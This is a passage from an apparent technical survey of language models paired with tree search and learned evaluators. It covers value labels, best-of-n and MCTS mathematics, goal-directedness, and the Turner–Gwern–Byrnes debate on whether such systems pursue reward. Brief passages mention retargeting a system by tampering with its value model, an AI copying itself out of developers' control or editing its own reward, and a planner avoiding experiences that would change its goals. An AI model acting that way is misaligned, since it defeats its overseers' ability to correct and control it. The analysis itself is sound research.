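More recent evaluators differ in what they output. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues still used a single number. Li and colleagues put a marker after each step and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" at that marker. Rahman and colleagues trained evaluators that write their verdicts in words, some with an explanation for each step. Other researchers read evaluations from the policy's own activations, and a later section covers this method.

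### The same proof with a different policy

Like any value, the label 0.625 depends on the model that continues the text. Suppose two other models continue from the same half-finished text.

| Model that finishes the proof | Successes out of 8 | Label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Weaker | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Stronger | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The value can change even if the model stays the same. If the original model's true chance of success is 0.625, and a program lets it try twice and keeps a proof that passes the checker, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.625)² = 0.86. The value would also change if the reward went only to proofs shorter than a page. A value estimate therefore depends on both the goal and the policy, so a low value alone doesn't show whether the text is bad or the policy is weak.

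The hard label is less sensitive to the policy but still depends on it. A model with a true success rate of 0.125 would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the label would then be 0.

This dependence causes errors when developers train an evaluator on one model's continuations and use it with another. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

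r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where r is the evaluator's score, q₁ the true success rate of the model that supplied the labels and q₂ that of the model now in use. If the evaluator gives the half-finished proof 0.7 and the weaker model is now writing, with a true rate of 0.125, the error is 0.575. Only 0.075 of this comes from imperfect training, and the other 0.5 comes from the change of model. More labels from the original model would reduce only the first part. When Qiao and colleagues had a weak 2-billion-parameter model finish solutions to visual mathematics problems, the evaluator's scores were too high on average, especially on problems unlike its training data.

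One remedy is to give the evaluator information about the policy. The evaluator in *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) receives a list of problems the policy has attempted and whether it solved each one, then predicts the policy's chance of solving a new problem. It can follow a policy through training without changing its own weights, whereas an ordinary value network needs constant retraining to keep up. However, it scores only the initial prompt, not a half-written answer.

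Setlur and colleagues instead choose the labelling policy, which they call the prover. A prover that can finish the proof from anywhere gives every step a value of 1, so a key lemma scores no higher than a sentence restating the theorem. A prover that always fails is equally uninformative. They also score each step by its progress, which is the value after the step minus the value before it, so a step that raises the value from 0.625 to 0.75 scores +0.125. In their experiments, provers somewhat weaker than the policy could still improve it substantially, because a prover's usefulness depends on whether the step affects its chance of success.

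### Correct so far or likely to succeed

A step can be correct without being useful, such as restating the theorem in a proof or writing a valid line of algebra that leads nowhere. A solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, if the model notices the slip or makes a second error that cancels it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers and found that many contained errors, more often on harder problems.

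Expected success is a forecast of whether the model will succeed, whereas correctness is a property of the text already written and is defined without reference to a policy. Correctness still limits what can follow if every step has to be sound. Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a solution that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. But a half-finished proof can be correct even if the model never finishes it.

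This explains the reversal in the comparison of label sources. An evaluator trained on labels from sampled continuations learns to predict whether the final answer will be correct, which helps in choosing among answers, while one trained on people's labels learns to find mistakes. The difference is largest on flawed solutions that reach the right answer. An evaluator trained on an open dataset of sampled continuations located the error in only 3.8% of these, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. The first evaluator is very poor at finding errors, but the high scores it gave these solutions were arguably correct as predictions, because the solutions did reach the right answer.

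The two kinds of score also combine differently. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. Multiplying value estimates gives the wrong result. In the earlier three-step mathematics problem, the value was 0.6 after the model chose algebra and 0.8 after a correct calculation, so the chance of success at that point is 0.8, not the product, 0.48. In tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, taking the last score worked best for evaluators trained on sampled continuations, but it worked worse than the product or the minimum for those trained on judgments by people or models.

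Developers mix the two meanings anyway. *CMCTS* (2025), a tree-search system for mathematics, uses a process reward model's probability that a step is "positive" directly as the step's value. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) treated a process reward model's score as the chance of success when deciding how many answers to sample, up to 64. For a small Llama model on a set of mathematics problems, a single answer was right 22.6% of the time and the best of 64 was right 47.6% of the time. The scores were so high that the program stopped after about one sample, and accuracy was 22.8%. After they retrained the evaluator's output on the Llama model's real success rates, the program used 64% of the allowed samples and accuracy rose to 46.2%.

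Park and colleagues describe the original scores as overconfident, probably partly because this evaluator, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had released, learned from hard labels that a judge had confirmed. It was built to detect errors, and a problem with no solution steps yet contains no errors. But Park and colleagues also found scores that were too high in an evaluator trained on sampled continuations, so being built to detect errors cannot be the whole explanation.

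Some newer evaluators score correctness and expected success separately. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one called DuaShepherd, which has an output for each and did better than a version with value estimates alone.

Forecasting is harder when the unfinished text records an agent's work. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested a language-model judge on 500 partly completed runs by a coding agent. The judge grew more confident as the runs went on, but its forecasts did not improve to match. Its scores could be used to rank runs stopped at the same step, but a rise in score during a run was not good evidence of progress.

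### What an evaluator does by itself

An evaluator only ranks states. In TS-LLM, separate search algorithms decide which continuation to keep. Suppose an evaluator gives two continuations of a proof scores of 0.8 and 0.2. A program that keeps the first will look as if it is trying to prove the theorem, while one that keeps the second, perhaps to collect examples of failed proofs, will look as if it is trying to fail. Both programs use the same evaluator, so the difference in their apparent goals comes from the rule that uses the scores.

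That rule can be a single line of code that picks the candidate with the highest score. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities because, as Park and colleagues note, only their order matters for this choice. Little therefore needs to be added to an evaluator to make a system that acts on its rankings, including the mistaken ones that search can exploit.

The measures of goal-directedness from the previous section give a similar answer. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is based on predicting a system's decisions, and an evaluator makes no decisions about the proof. If an observer counted the score as a decision and accuracy as the utility, a good evaluator would be rated highly goal-directed. But its goal would be to forecast accurately, and it would achieve this as well by giving a low score to a proof that fails as by giving a high score to one that succeeds.

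## How search turns scores into choices

Search procedures differ in how often they use the evaluator's scores. The simplest one uses them once, after the model has finished several answers, while tree search can use them dozens of times to choose a single word.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a program has the model write n complete answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the evaluator scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. Best-of-n returns B whenever at least one sample is B, which has probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This is 51% for two samples, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen.

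Best-of-n can only move the output a limited distance from what the model would have written, however extreme the scores are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two satisfies

KL(best-of-n, model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can see why by ranking each possible answer by u, the fraction of the model's answers that score below it. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which makes high ranks more likely. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. The average of ln u over these answers is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound if some do.

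The bound is 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.91 for a thousand. In the A/B example, the actual divergence for four samples is 0.45. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so each further step away from the model's usual output requires many more samples than the last.

### Value-guided beam search

Best-of-n uses as much computation on an answer that went wrong in its first line as on a good one. Value-guided beam search scores unfinished text. Suppose a program keeps two partial proofs at a time. It has the model write three possible next steps for each, scores the six extended proofs, and keeps the two with the highest scores. It repeats this until the proofs are complete. If the program keeps only one proof at a time, it takes the highest-scoring step each time.

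The program cannot return to a proof it has dropped, so one bad score can make it discard the right one. This risk is greater when each step is a single token. Feng and colleagues used a reward model to score responses from a small GPT-2 model. The average reward was 0.32 when the program always took the model's most likely token, but −1.30 when it took the token with the highest estimated value.

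*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a chatbot trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that trains a value model alongside the policy. Developers usually discard the value model afterwards. When Liu and colleagues used it to choose among the most likely next tokens, the average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89. Both procedures looked only one token ahead, and neither used the language model's probabilities to choose among the candidates.

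### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search looks further ahead and combines the evaluator's scores with the model's probabilities. The program builds a tree in which each node is a text so far and each branch is a possible continuation. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, it repeats four steps, typically 50 times for each token of the answer:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score, then does the same at the next node, until it reaches a node it has not explored.
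2. **Expand.** The language model gives probabilities for the next token at that node, and the program adds the likeliest ones as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The value model scores the text at that node. If the text is complete, the program uses its actual reward instead.
4. **Back up.** The program adds one visit to every node on the path back to the start and updates the average values along it. For example, if a branch has an average of 0.6 after three visits and the next visit returns 0.8, the average becomes (3 × 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.65.

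The selection score of a branch is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value found so far along the branch.
- P is the probability that the language model gives to it.
- N is the number of visits to the node where the branches divide, and n is the number of visits to this branch.
- c sets how much the program explores.

The second term is large for branches to which the model assigns a high probability and that the program has rarely visited. It shrinks as the program visits a branch more, so the program keeps returning to a branch only if its values are good. After the last repetition, the program chooses a token by either taking the most visited branch or sampling a branch in proportion to n^(1/τ), where n is the branch's number of visits and a lower τ favours the most visited branch more strongly. It then repeats the search for the next token, reusing the part of the tree that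 still applies.

The scale of the values matters because the program adds them to a term based on probabilities. Liu and colleagues' value model could produce numbers in the tens. When unvisited branches started with a value of zero, the first branch visited could score so much higher than the others that the search hardly explored them. Liu and colleagues solved this by giving each unvisited branch the value of the node above it.

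With the same kind of evaluator, tree search raised the average reward in the two experiments where choosing token by token had failed. The average reached 2.22 in Feng and colleagues' test and 1.75 in the chatbot test, where the gain was small.

### The same model with two different goals

The A/B example shows how the selection rule balances the model's probabilities against the evaluator's scores. For simplicity, the example assumes that both scores are known from the start, that each stays the same on every visit, and that c is 1. The first visit to the starting text counts towards N, so N is 1 when the program makes its first selection.

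| Selection | Score of A | Score of B | Branch visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4 + 0.7 × 1/1 = 1.10 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.90 | A |
| 2nd | 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.41/2 = 0.89 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.41/1 = 1.02 | B |
| 3rd | 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.73/2 = 1.01 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.73/2 = 0.86 | A |
| 101st | 0.4 + 0.7 × 10.05/29 = 0.643 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 10.05/73 = 0.641 | A |

A leads at first because the model prefers it. After fourteen selections, the branches are tied at seven visits each, and A never leads again. After 100 selections, B has 72 visits and A has 28. After 1,000, B has about 90% of the visits. The model's preference has less influence as the search gets longer.

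With the two scores swapped, so that A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, A has 90 visits and B has 10 after 100 selections, and the program chooses A. The language model's weights, its probabilities and the search code haven't changed. This is retargeting, which means changing what the system pursues by replacing only its objective. A language model without search would need a new prompt or further training to change its preference in this way.

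The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. In reinforcement learning, a reward makes lasting changes to the model's weights, while in search it guides the work on one problem and leaves the weights unchanged. The objective of a system with external search is therefore unusually easy to find and change, which helps both developers who want to correct it and attackers. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who tampered with the value model could make the system write harmful text that the policy alone would not have produced.

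Their own experiments don't test retargeting cleanly, because they used separately trained policies to steer text towards positive and negative sentiment. Retargeting also has less effect when the model gives the new target a very low probability. If the model gave B a probability of 0.0001, B might never enter the tree, in which case its score would make no difference.

### From predictor to maximizer

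A simple formula describes the range between copying the model and always taking the highest score. The tilted policy gives each option y the probability

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(V(y)/b)

where p(y) is the model's probability, V(y) is the evaluator's score and b sets how much the scores count. When b is very large, the exponential is nearly the same for every option, and the policy matches the language model. As b approaches zero, the policy almost always takes the option with the highest score among those to which the model gives any probability.

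In the A/B example with b = 1, the weights are 0.7 × e^0.4 = 1.04 for A and 0.3 × e^0.6 = 0.55 for B, so the policy chooses B 34% of the time, only slightly more than the model's 30%. With b = 0.1, the weights are 38 and 121, and the policy chooses B 76% of the time. The two options are equally likely at b = 0.24.

The tilted policy is also the one that maximizes

expected score − b × KL(policy, model)

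This has the same form as the reinforcement learning objective with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and b corresponds to β. Tree search and best-of-n do not follow the formula exactly, but as the number of visits or samples grows, they move along the same range.

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) assigns a number to each point in this range. With two options, it depends only on how often a system picks the better one. The table uses the evaluator's score as the utility and the signed version of MEG, which is negative when a system favours the worse option.

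| How the system chooses | Chance of B | Signed MEG, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30% | −0.08 |
| Tilted policy, b = 1 | 34% | −0.05 |
| Tree search, 100 visits, choice in proportion to visits | 72% | 0.10 |
| Tilted policy, b = 0.1 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Best of 4 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Tree search, 1,000 visits, choice in proportion to visits | 90% | 0.36 |
| Best of 16 | 99.7% | 0.67 |
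| Tree search, 100 visits, most visited branch | 100% | 0.69 |

The two entries for tree search with 100 visits use the same tree and differ only in the last line of the program. Drawing a branch at random scores 0.10, while taking the leading branch scores 0.69. By this measure, a system can go from weakly to maximally goal-directed without any change in its model, its evaluator or the amount of search.

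These scores cover one choice, measured against the evaluator's ranking. If the evaluator is wrong and A is better, the same behaviour scores −0.69 when measured against real success.

### What search has gained in practice

The early experiments used small models and short texts. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive way. Given the opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", the policy favoured "bad" as the next word, while tree search chose "person" and reached a positive ending. Across the test set, tree search raised the share of positive continuations from 52% to 87%. In the reverse task, it raised the share of negative ones from 65% to 91%.

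Best-of-50 with the same value model gained almost nothing in either task. About half of the policy's samples were already positive in the first task, so most sets of 50 presumably included a positive one. The value model must have been poor at recognizing it among finished texts, though it was good enough to guide the writing. Tree search improved the quality that the reward measured, but readers in both tasks judged its text less relevant to the prompt than the policy's own text. The reward did not measure relevance.

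Search uses much more computation, so a fair comparison gives the alternatives the same amount. Feng and colleagues did this by counting tokens. The table compares their results for a single attempt, sampling with an outcome reward model, and AlphaZero-style tree search. For the first two tasks, the sampling method added up the reward model's scores for each distinct answer and chose the answer with the highest total. For chess, it chose the sample with the highest score.

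| Task | Single attempt | Sampling with scores | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.4% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Making 24 from four numbers (Game24) | 12.7% | 50.6% | 63.3% |
| Winning chess endgames | 58.1% | 73.8% | 96.9% |

Tree search had no advantage in school mathematics, where sampling more answers did as well. It helped most in chess endgames, which can need long sequences of moves. In such tasks, a bad early move can ruin the rest of the attempt, and a program that scores only finished attempts can't correct it partway through.

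Good results also depend on the evaluator. Feng and colleagues kept the same fine-tuned Llama model and the same search, and changed only the source of the scores. On Game24, accuracy was 64.8% with a learned value function, 21.0% when GPT-3.5 judged the steps from a prompt, and 9.2% when an untrained Llama model did. The model reached 12.7% without search, so searching with a bad evaluator can be worse than not searching at all.

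Search for agents has to deal with websites and files as well as text. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model proposes up to five actions on a web page and the program tries them on the actual site, most promising first. To score a page, the program asks GPT-4o 20 times whether the task is complete (1), on the way to completion (0.5) or failing (0), and averages the answers. After at most 20 expansions, it goes to the best page found and starts the next search there. GPT-4o is also given the user's instruction, so changing the instruction changes the goal of the search.

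*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) applied Monte Carlo tree search to fixing faults in real software projects. Its evaluator is a language model that gives each step a score and a written explanation. When the program returns to an earlier point in the tree, it passes the explanation to the model that proposes actions. In one case, the agent had stopped because its tests passed, but the evaluator gave the result a low score and pointed out missing tests. The agent then wrote new tests. After these failed, it fixed the fault.

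Later work tests search on longer tasks with stronger models. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) uses trip and shopping-list planning, where a plan is correct only if it meets every requirement. One travel plan scored 93.8% on individual requirements but failed because it included the same attraction twice. Ordinary tree search treats "flight, then hotel" and "hotel, then flight" as unrelated paths even if they lead to the same bookings. HyperMCTS also records how well each combination of decisions has worked anywhere in the tree and adds this to the selection score. A verifier scores each finished plan, so the method uses no learned value function.

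| System | Task | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 910 tasks on websites | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| Antoniades and colleagues | 300 software faults | GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Travel and shopping plans | Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6% | 47.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Travel and shopping plans | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.6% | 41.5% |

Search did not change the models' weights, and the models had proposed every action in the extra successes. Search therefore brought out abilities that a single attempt had left unused. If goal-directedness depends on using available capabilities, this is evidence that the whole system was more goal-directed than the model alone.

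Some of the gain comes from making more attempts, not from the tree. In Xiao and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.6-27B, a method that revises its attempts after feedback reached 36.7%, compared with 40.0% for the best of the earlier tree searches. With the older Qwen3.5-27B, revising attempts did slightly better than all the earlier tree searches. On a subset of 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues compared their tree search with running the agent several times and keeping the best run. Repeated running levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, while tree search reached 37.0%.

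*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) let a GPT-5.2 agent doing web research continue a line of inquiry, open another, or abandon one and go back. A language model rates the value, uncertainty and risk of each choice from 0 to 2, and the program picks the choice with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. Uncertainty counts in a choice's favour because trying it may bring new information. The system scored 56.3% on a set of difficult research questions, compared with 48.0% without the options to open or abandon a line of inquiry, and 52.0% with those options but without the ratings.

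On 100 questions from BrowseComp, a harder test of the same kind, TreeSeeker scored 47.0%. Shi and colleagues list a reported score of 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research, so a model with added external search does not necessarily outscore a system built for the task.

More search does not always improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaZero-style search on school mathematics with increasing token budgets. Accuracy was 56.0% with up to 2,000 tokens, 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000, and 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. In the search trees behind wrong answers, they found that most visits went to a few branches, leaving the rest little explored.

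They fixed this by dividing the visits more evenly at the start. With eight candidates and 24 visits, for example, the program visits all eight once, drops the worse half, visits the remaining four twice each, drops half again and visits the last two four times each. They also added random noise to vary the candidates. With the same model and evaluator, accuracy at the largest budget rose to 58.4%. Long searches can also favor candidates whose scores are mistakenly high, but here changing the selection procedure was enough to remove the decline.

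### Options that search never reaches

A search over sentences misses many options because the program can sample only a few at each point. Feng and colleagues allowed between 5 and 20, depending on the task. On Game24, sampling more options increased accuracy from 41.6% with 6 options to 63.3% with 20 and 74.5% with 50. Searching over tokens instead is slow. Liu and colleagues estimate that 50 repetitions per token would take about 100 times as long as ordinary writing if the program reused none of its earlier work.

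Search also assumes that a program can undo a step. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, classifies reasoning steps and program code as reversible, because deleting text restores the earlier state. In the same comparison, actions on websites may or may not be reversible, and a remark to another person is not. Koh and colleagues return to an earlier page by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led there. This works on a test site, but on a real one, a program that is still comparing options might place an order it cannot cancel. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions during the search or trying them in a learned simulation of the website. HyperMCTS also needs tasks that a program can replay or simulate.

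Even with a perfect evaluator, the program can choose only among options that the model generates. Suppose a third continuation, C, deserves a score of 0.99, but the model writes it once in a thousand attempts. Best-of-16 has a 1.6% chance of sampling it. When Koh and colleagues replaced their evaluator with the true reward on the 200 web tasks, success rose only from 37.0% to 43.5%. The agent was limited to five actions, which made some tasks impossible, and the true reward gave no credit for partial progress. But better scores alone would not have solved most of the remaining tasks.

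The software agents had a similar limit. With GPT-4o, at least one of five attempts was correct for 34.0% of the faults, and the system's final choice was correct for 31.0%, so perfect selection would have added only three percentage points. TreeSeeker's score on the BrowseComp questions fell from 47.0% with GPT-5.2 to 7.7% with the older GPT-4.1. In each test, the model both proposed and rated the lines of inquiry, so the drop does not show how much each role contributed.

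Written feedback can partly overcome this limit because it changes what the model proposes next. Antoniades and colleagues found that without the evaluator's explanations, their agent often took a very similar action when the program sent it back to try again.

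## Whether the combined system pursues the reward, the value estimate or neither

A language model with external search favours the continuations that its evaluator scores highest. The evaluator usually learned those scores from rewards, so it is tempting to conclude that the whole system pursues reward. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. *The system compares alternatives by an explicit score.* Anyone can confirm this by reading the code.
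2. *A system that does this is an optimizer.* This follows from the definition that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019. They counted the tree search that engineers had programmed for Go, chess and shogi as an optimizer.
3. *An optimizer's behaviour is directed at its objective.* Hubinger and colleagues assumed this. The assumption suits long searches better than short ones, because the language model's own probabilities decide most choices in a short search. A system that barely searches may pursue neither the reward nor the value estimate.
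4. *The objective is the reward.* Researchers disagree about this, because the search mostly uses the evaluator's scores, which are only estimates of reward.

The system is not a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote its search algorithm. The learned model supplies the objective for that search, an arrangement Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization.

When a network learns its own search, training judges only the results, so a wrong objective can survive if it happens to produce good choices. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing the search themselves and training an evaluator to predict reward, because training then corrects a bad prediction even if it would have led to a good choice. But the search can still pursue the wrong objective, because the training data cannot settle how to score situations unlike any in it. For example, if a system is trained to find doors in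 mazes where every door is red, an evaluator that learned to score red objects highly would fit the data perfectly, and the search would then lead to red objects.

### Where the reward enters the search

As *MiniZero* (2023) describes, AlphaZero's search scores unfinished positions with the network's estimates. It scores finished games with the real result. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game and uses the network's estimate even for finished games.

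The average value of a branch in an AlphaZero-style search is therefore a mixture:

Q = (1 − f) · v̄ + f · z̄

Here f is the fraction of visits that ended at a finished game or text, z̄ is the average real reward on those visits, and v̄ is the average estimate on the others.

Suppose a program searches for a proof, and a proof checker gives a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. One branch cites a famous theorem that doesn't quite apply. The evaluator scores this branch at 0.9 because proofs that cited famous theorems usually succeeded in training. But only a tenth of the finished proofs from this branch pass the checker. Another branch proves a small lemma, and the evaluator correctly scores it at 0.5.

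For the branch with the misapplied theorem, Q = 0.9 − 0.8f, where f is the fraction of visits there that have reached a finished proof. Q drops below 0.5 only when f is above one half, so the program will favor the bad branch until then.

Many language-model systems have no proof checker. In Feng and colleagues' TS-LLM, the same network could score both unfinished and finished answers. If a system relies only on such scores, its search never uses the true reward, even if it completes every answer.

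### Turner, Gwern and Byrnes

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would choose getting the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't build a planner.

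Turner later argued that the lesson also applies to AlphaZero. In Turner's view, a program that mainly used the reward itself to guide its search would optimize reward. But AlphaZero uses a learned evaluator to guide its search, so it may pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger".

The essayist Gwern replied that the evaluator gets its estimates from reward and that the system eventually corrects errors in those estimates. With enough search, the tree would reach the end of every possible game, and real results would replace all the estimates. Gwern compared the network to a cache, which stores earlier results so that a program doesn't have to repeat a calculation, but doesn't change what the program calculates.

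Gwern also pointed out that Go and chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search gave up pieces or territory when they were ahead, to make the win safer, and took large risks when they were behind. Their trees recorded wins and losses but not margins. This style of play is good evidence that the programs weren't simply trying to capture pieces. However, a program that maximized an accurate estimate of its chance of winning would play the same way, so the evidence does not show whether the programs pursued the reward or the estimate.

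The argument about unlimited search is hard to apply in practice because real searches can't check every possibility and have to rely on estimates for most of their decisions. Go has about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. Even a language model that considers only five options at each of ten steps could produce nearly ten million answers.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that an agent of this kind plans towards its learned value function and uses the real reward only in rare cases, such as when a game is about to end. His example is an AI considering a new idea for a microscope. Nobody could write a reward function that scores a vague idea before anyone has tried it, but a learned value function can score it. Byrnes also doubts that the value function would converge to the true reward in the real world, where conditions change, an agent cannot try every action, and some actions are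 irreversible.

A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the dispute, describes AlphaZero as optimizing a combination of predicted and actual reward, which agrees with the formula for Q. The same contributor says best-of-n sampling optimizes reward because it picks the answer with the highest reward-model score. That is literally true if developers also used the score as the reward in training, although the score is only an estimate of what people want.

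Suppose engineers took a fully trained AlphaZero and changed the rules so that losing earned +1 and winning −1, without retraining the network. Early in a game, the search would reach only unfinished positions, so the old value estimates would lead the program to play for a win. Near the end, the search would reach finished games, and the program would start choosing losing moves. MuZero would play for a win throughout, because its search never uses the real result. If training resumed, both programs would gradually learn to lose. Turner and Byrnes are therefore right about the play before retraining, and Gwern about its eventual effect.

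### While the evaluator trains and after it is frozen

*Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes agents whose training stops before deployment from agents that keep learning. The first kind still chooses actions, but nothing adjusts its aims anymore.

In the proof example, suppose the program searches too little to reach finished proofs, so it tries the misapplied theorem. Suppose also that each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual result. After n attempts, the estimate will average

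0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

This estimate falls below 0.5 after the seventh attempt, and the program switches to the lemma. The program follows the value estimate on every attempt, but over the series its choices shift towards the option that earns more reward. If the evaluator were frozen, the program would keep choosing the misapplied theorem and succeed 10% of the time, when it could succeed 50% of the time.

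Training corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. The program tries an option it scores too highly and learns from the result, but it may never try one it scores too low, so it gets no result that could raise the score. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would rate the drug highly, but they never take it, so their low estimate of its value persists. Avoiding the drug is good for them, but it also shows how a planner can avoid experiences that would change its goals.

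The reward can also correct the value estimate too late. Byrnes mentions plans in which an AI copies itself out of its developers' control or edits its own reward function. The reward may lower the estimated value of such a plan, but only after the AI has carried it out.

Training also has no tendency to make an evaluator represent reward as such. For a squared-error loss, the gradient is

2(v − z) × gradient of v

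which is zero whenever the prediction v equals the result z. An evaluator that predicts reward perfectly from the presence of red doors gets no further correction, even if it has learned nothing about the reward itself. Byrnes makes a similar point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and later learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. The child does not automatically start to want the brain signals, because the idea of candy already predicts the reward and leaves no error to correct.

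The answer therefore depends on whether the evaluator is still learning and on whether the search can obtain real rewards:

| | The search can check finished attempts | The search has only learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator still in training | Pursues a mixture of reward and estimates. More search and more training both correct errors. | Pursues the estimates. Training corrects errors about options that the program tries. |
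| Evaluator frozen | Pursues a mixture of reward and estimates. Only more search corrects errors. | Pursues the estimates. Nothing corrects them. |

Gwern's position is strongest for AlphaZero's own training, in which the program could play millions of games, each with an exact result and no lasting consequences. The weakest case for it is a frozen evaluator without a checker. Koh and colleagues' web agent was close to this, because GPT-4o was not retrained when one of its ratings turned out to be wrong.

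In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an answer apparently by Gwern accepts that correction may fail because the training process may no longer exist, may be too slow to matter, or may be changed by the system it trained. The answer also explains how a network with frozen weights can respond to reward. Suppose a network learns to choose between two levers, and the lever that gives the reward then changes. A network that takes no input keeps choosing the old lever until someone retrains it. A network that takes its recent rewards as input can learn to switch after about five failures, with no change to its weights. A language model that reads its test results can adapt in a similar way, so its behaviour can change even if the evaluator is frozen.

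*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* offers a way to reconcile the positions. Byrnes imagines an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. If the agent gives a situation ten points of desire but the reward is minus five, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the mismatch. The agent pursues its current desires, while the agent and the demon together maximize reward. In a language model with search, the evaluator corresponds to the desires and the training process to the demon. The combination maximizes reward only while training continues, and only to the extent that training succeeds in correcting the evaluator.

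### When accurate estimates still miss the reward

A value function estimates how much reward a particular policy would earn from a given state. A search can continue from that state better than the policy would, so even a perfectly accurate value function can lead it away from the greatest reward.

Suppose one unfinished proof has a 0.6 chance of success whatever the next step is. Another will succeed if the model writes one particular next step, which it does 30% of the time, and will fail otherwise. The values under the model's own policy are 0.6 and 0.3, so a program that compares them keeps the first proof. But if it kept the second and sampled eight next steps, it would find the right one 94% of the time, and an accurate evaluator would recognize it.

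The best value that any policy could achieve, V*, satisfies the equation

V*(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + V*(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. A search that used V* would pursue reward in the fullest sense. For the proof that needs the particular step, V* is 1, while an accurate evaluator trained on the model's own attempts gives 0.3. As with the change of model that Qiao and colleagues studied, more training data from the same policy would not close this gap.

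### Steered optimizers

*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a kind of two-layer system in which engineers write the planner but its goals are learned. The inner layer learns about the world, makes plans and acts. The outer layer monitors the inner layer in real time and steers it, in the simplest case by sending rewards. The inner layer learns what tends to bring reward, adopts those things as goals and plans to achieve them. Byrnes believes that the human brain works roughly like this, with older parts steering the neocortex.

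Engineers design a steered optimizer to plan and form goals, but they generally do not know what its goals are at a given time. In the usual picture of a mesa-optimizer, by contrast, training searches through possible algorithms and happens to find one that plans, and nobody knows in advance whether that algorithm has an objective.

Byrnes explains why it may be impossible for engineers to write a goal, such as making paperclips, into the code. A system that learns about the world from scratch has no concept of a paperclip in its source code, so engineers cannot refer to one until the system has run for a while and formed the concept. They have to steer the system while it learns.

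A language model with external search has some of these features:

| Steered optimizer | Language model with external search |
|---|---|
| Engineers write the planner | Yes, they write the search code |
| The system builds its own model of the world | Yes, but mostly from existing text, before any search |
| Signals shape its goals while it runs | Only if the evaluator continues to train |
| It learns during one or a few very long runs | It usually works on many separate tasks |
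| Its goals become hard to read as it learns | The evaluator is easy to find and replace, but the reasons for its scores are hard to read |

The comparison matches how the system divides work among its parts, but often not how the system is steered. If the evaluator is frozen, the system is better described as a planner whose goals someone shaped earlier. An AlphaZero-style training loop fits the comparison better because it alternates between search and learning.

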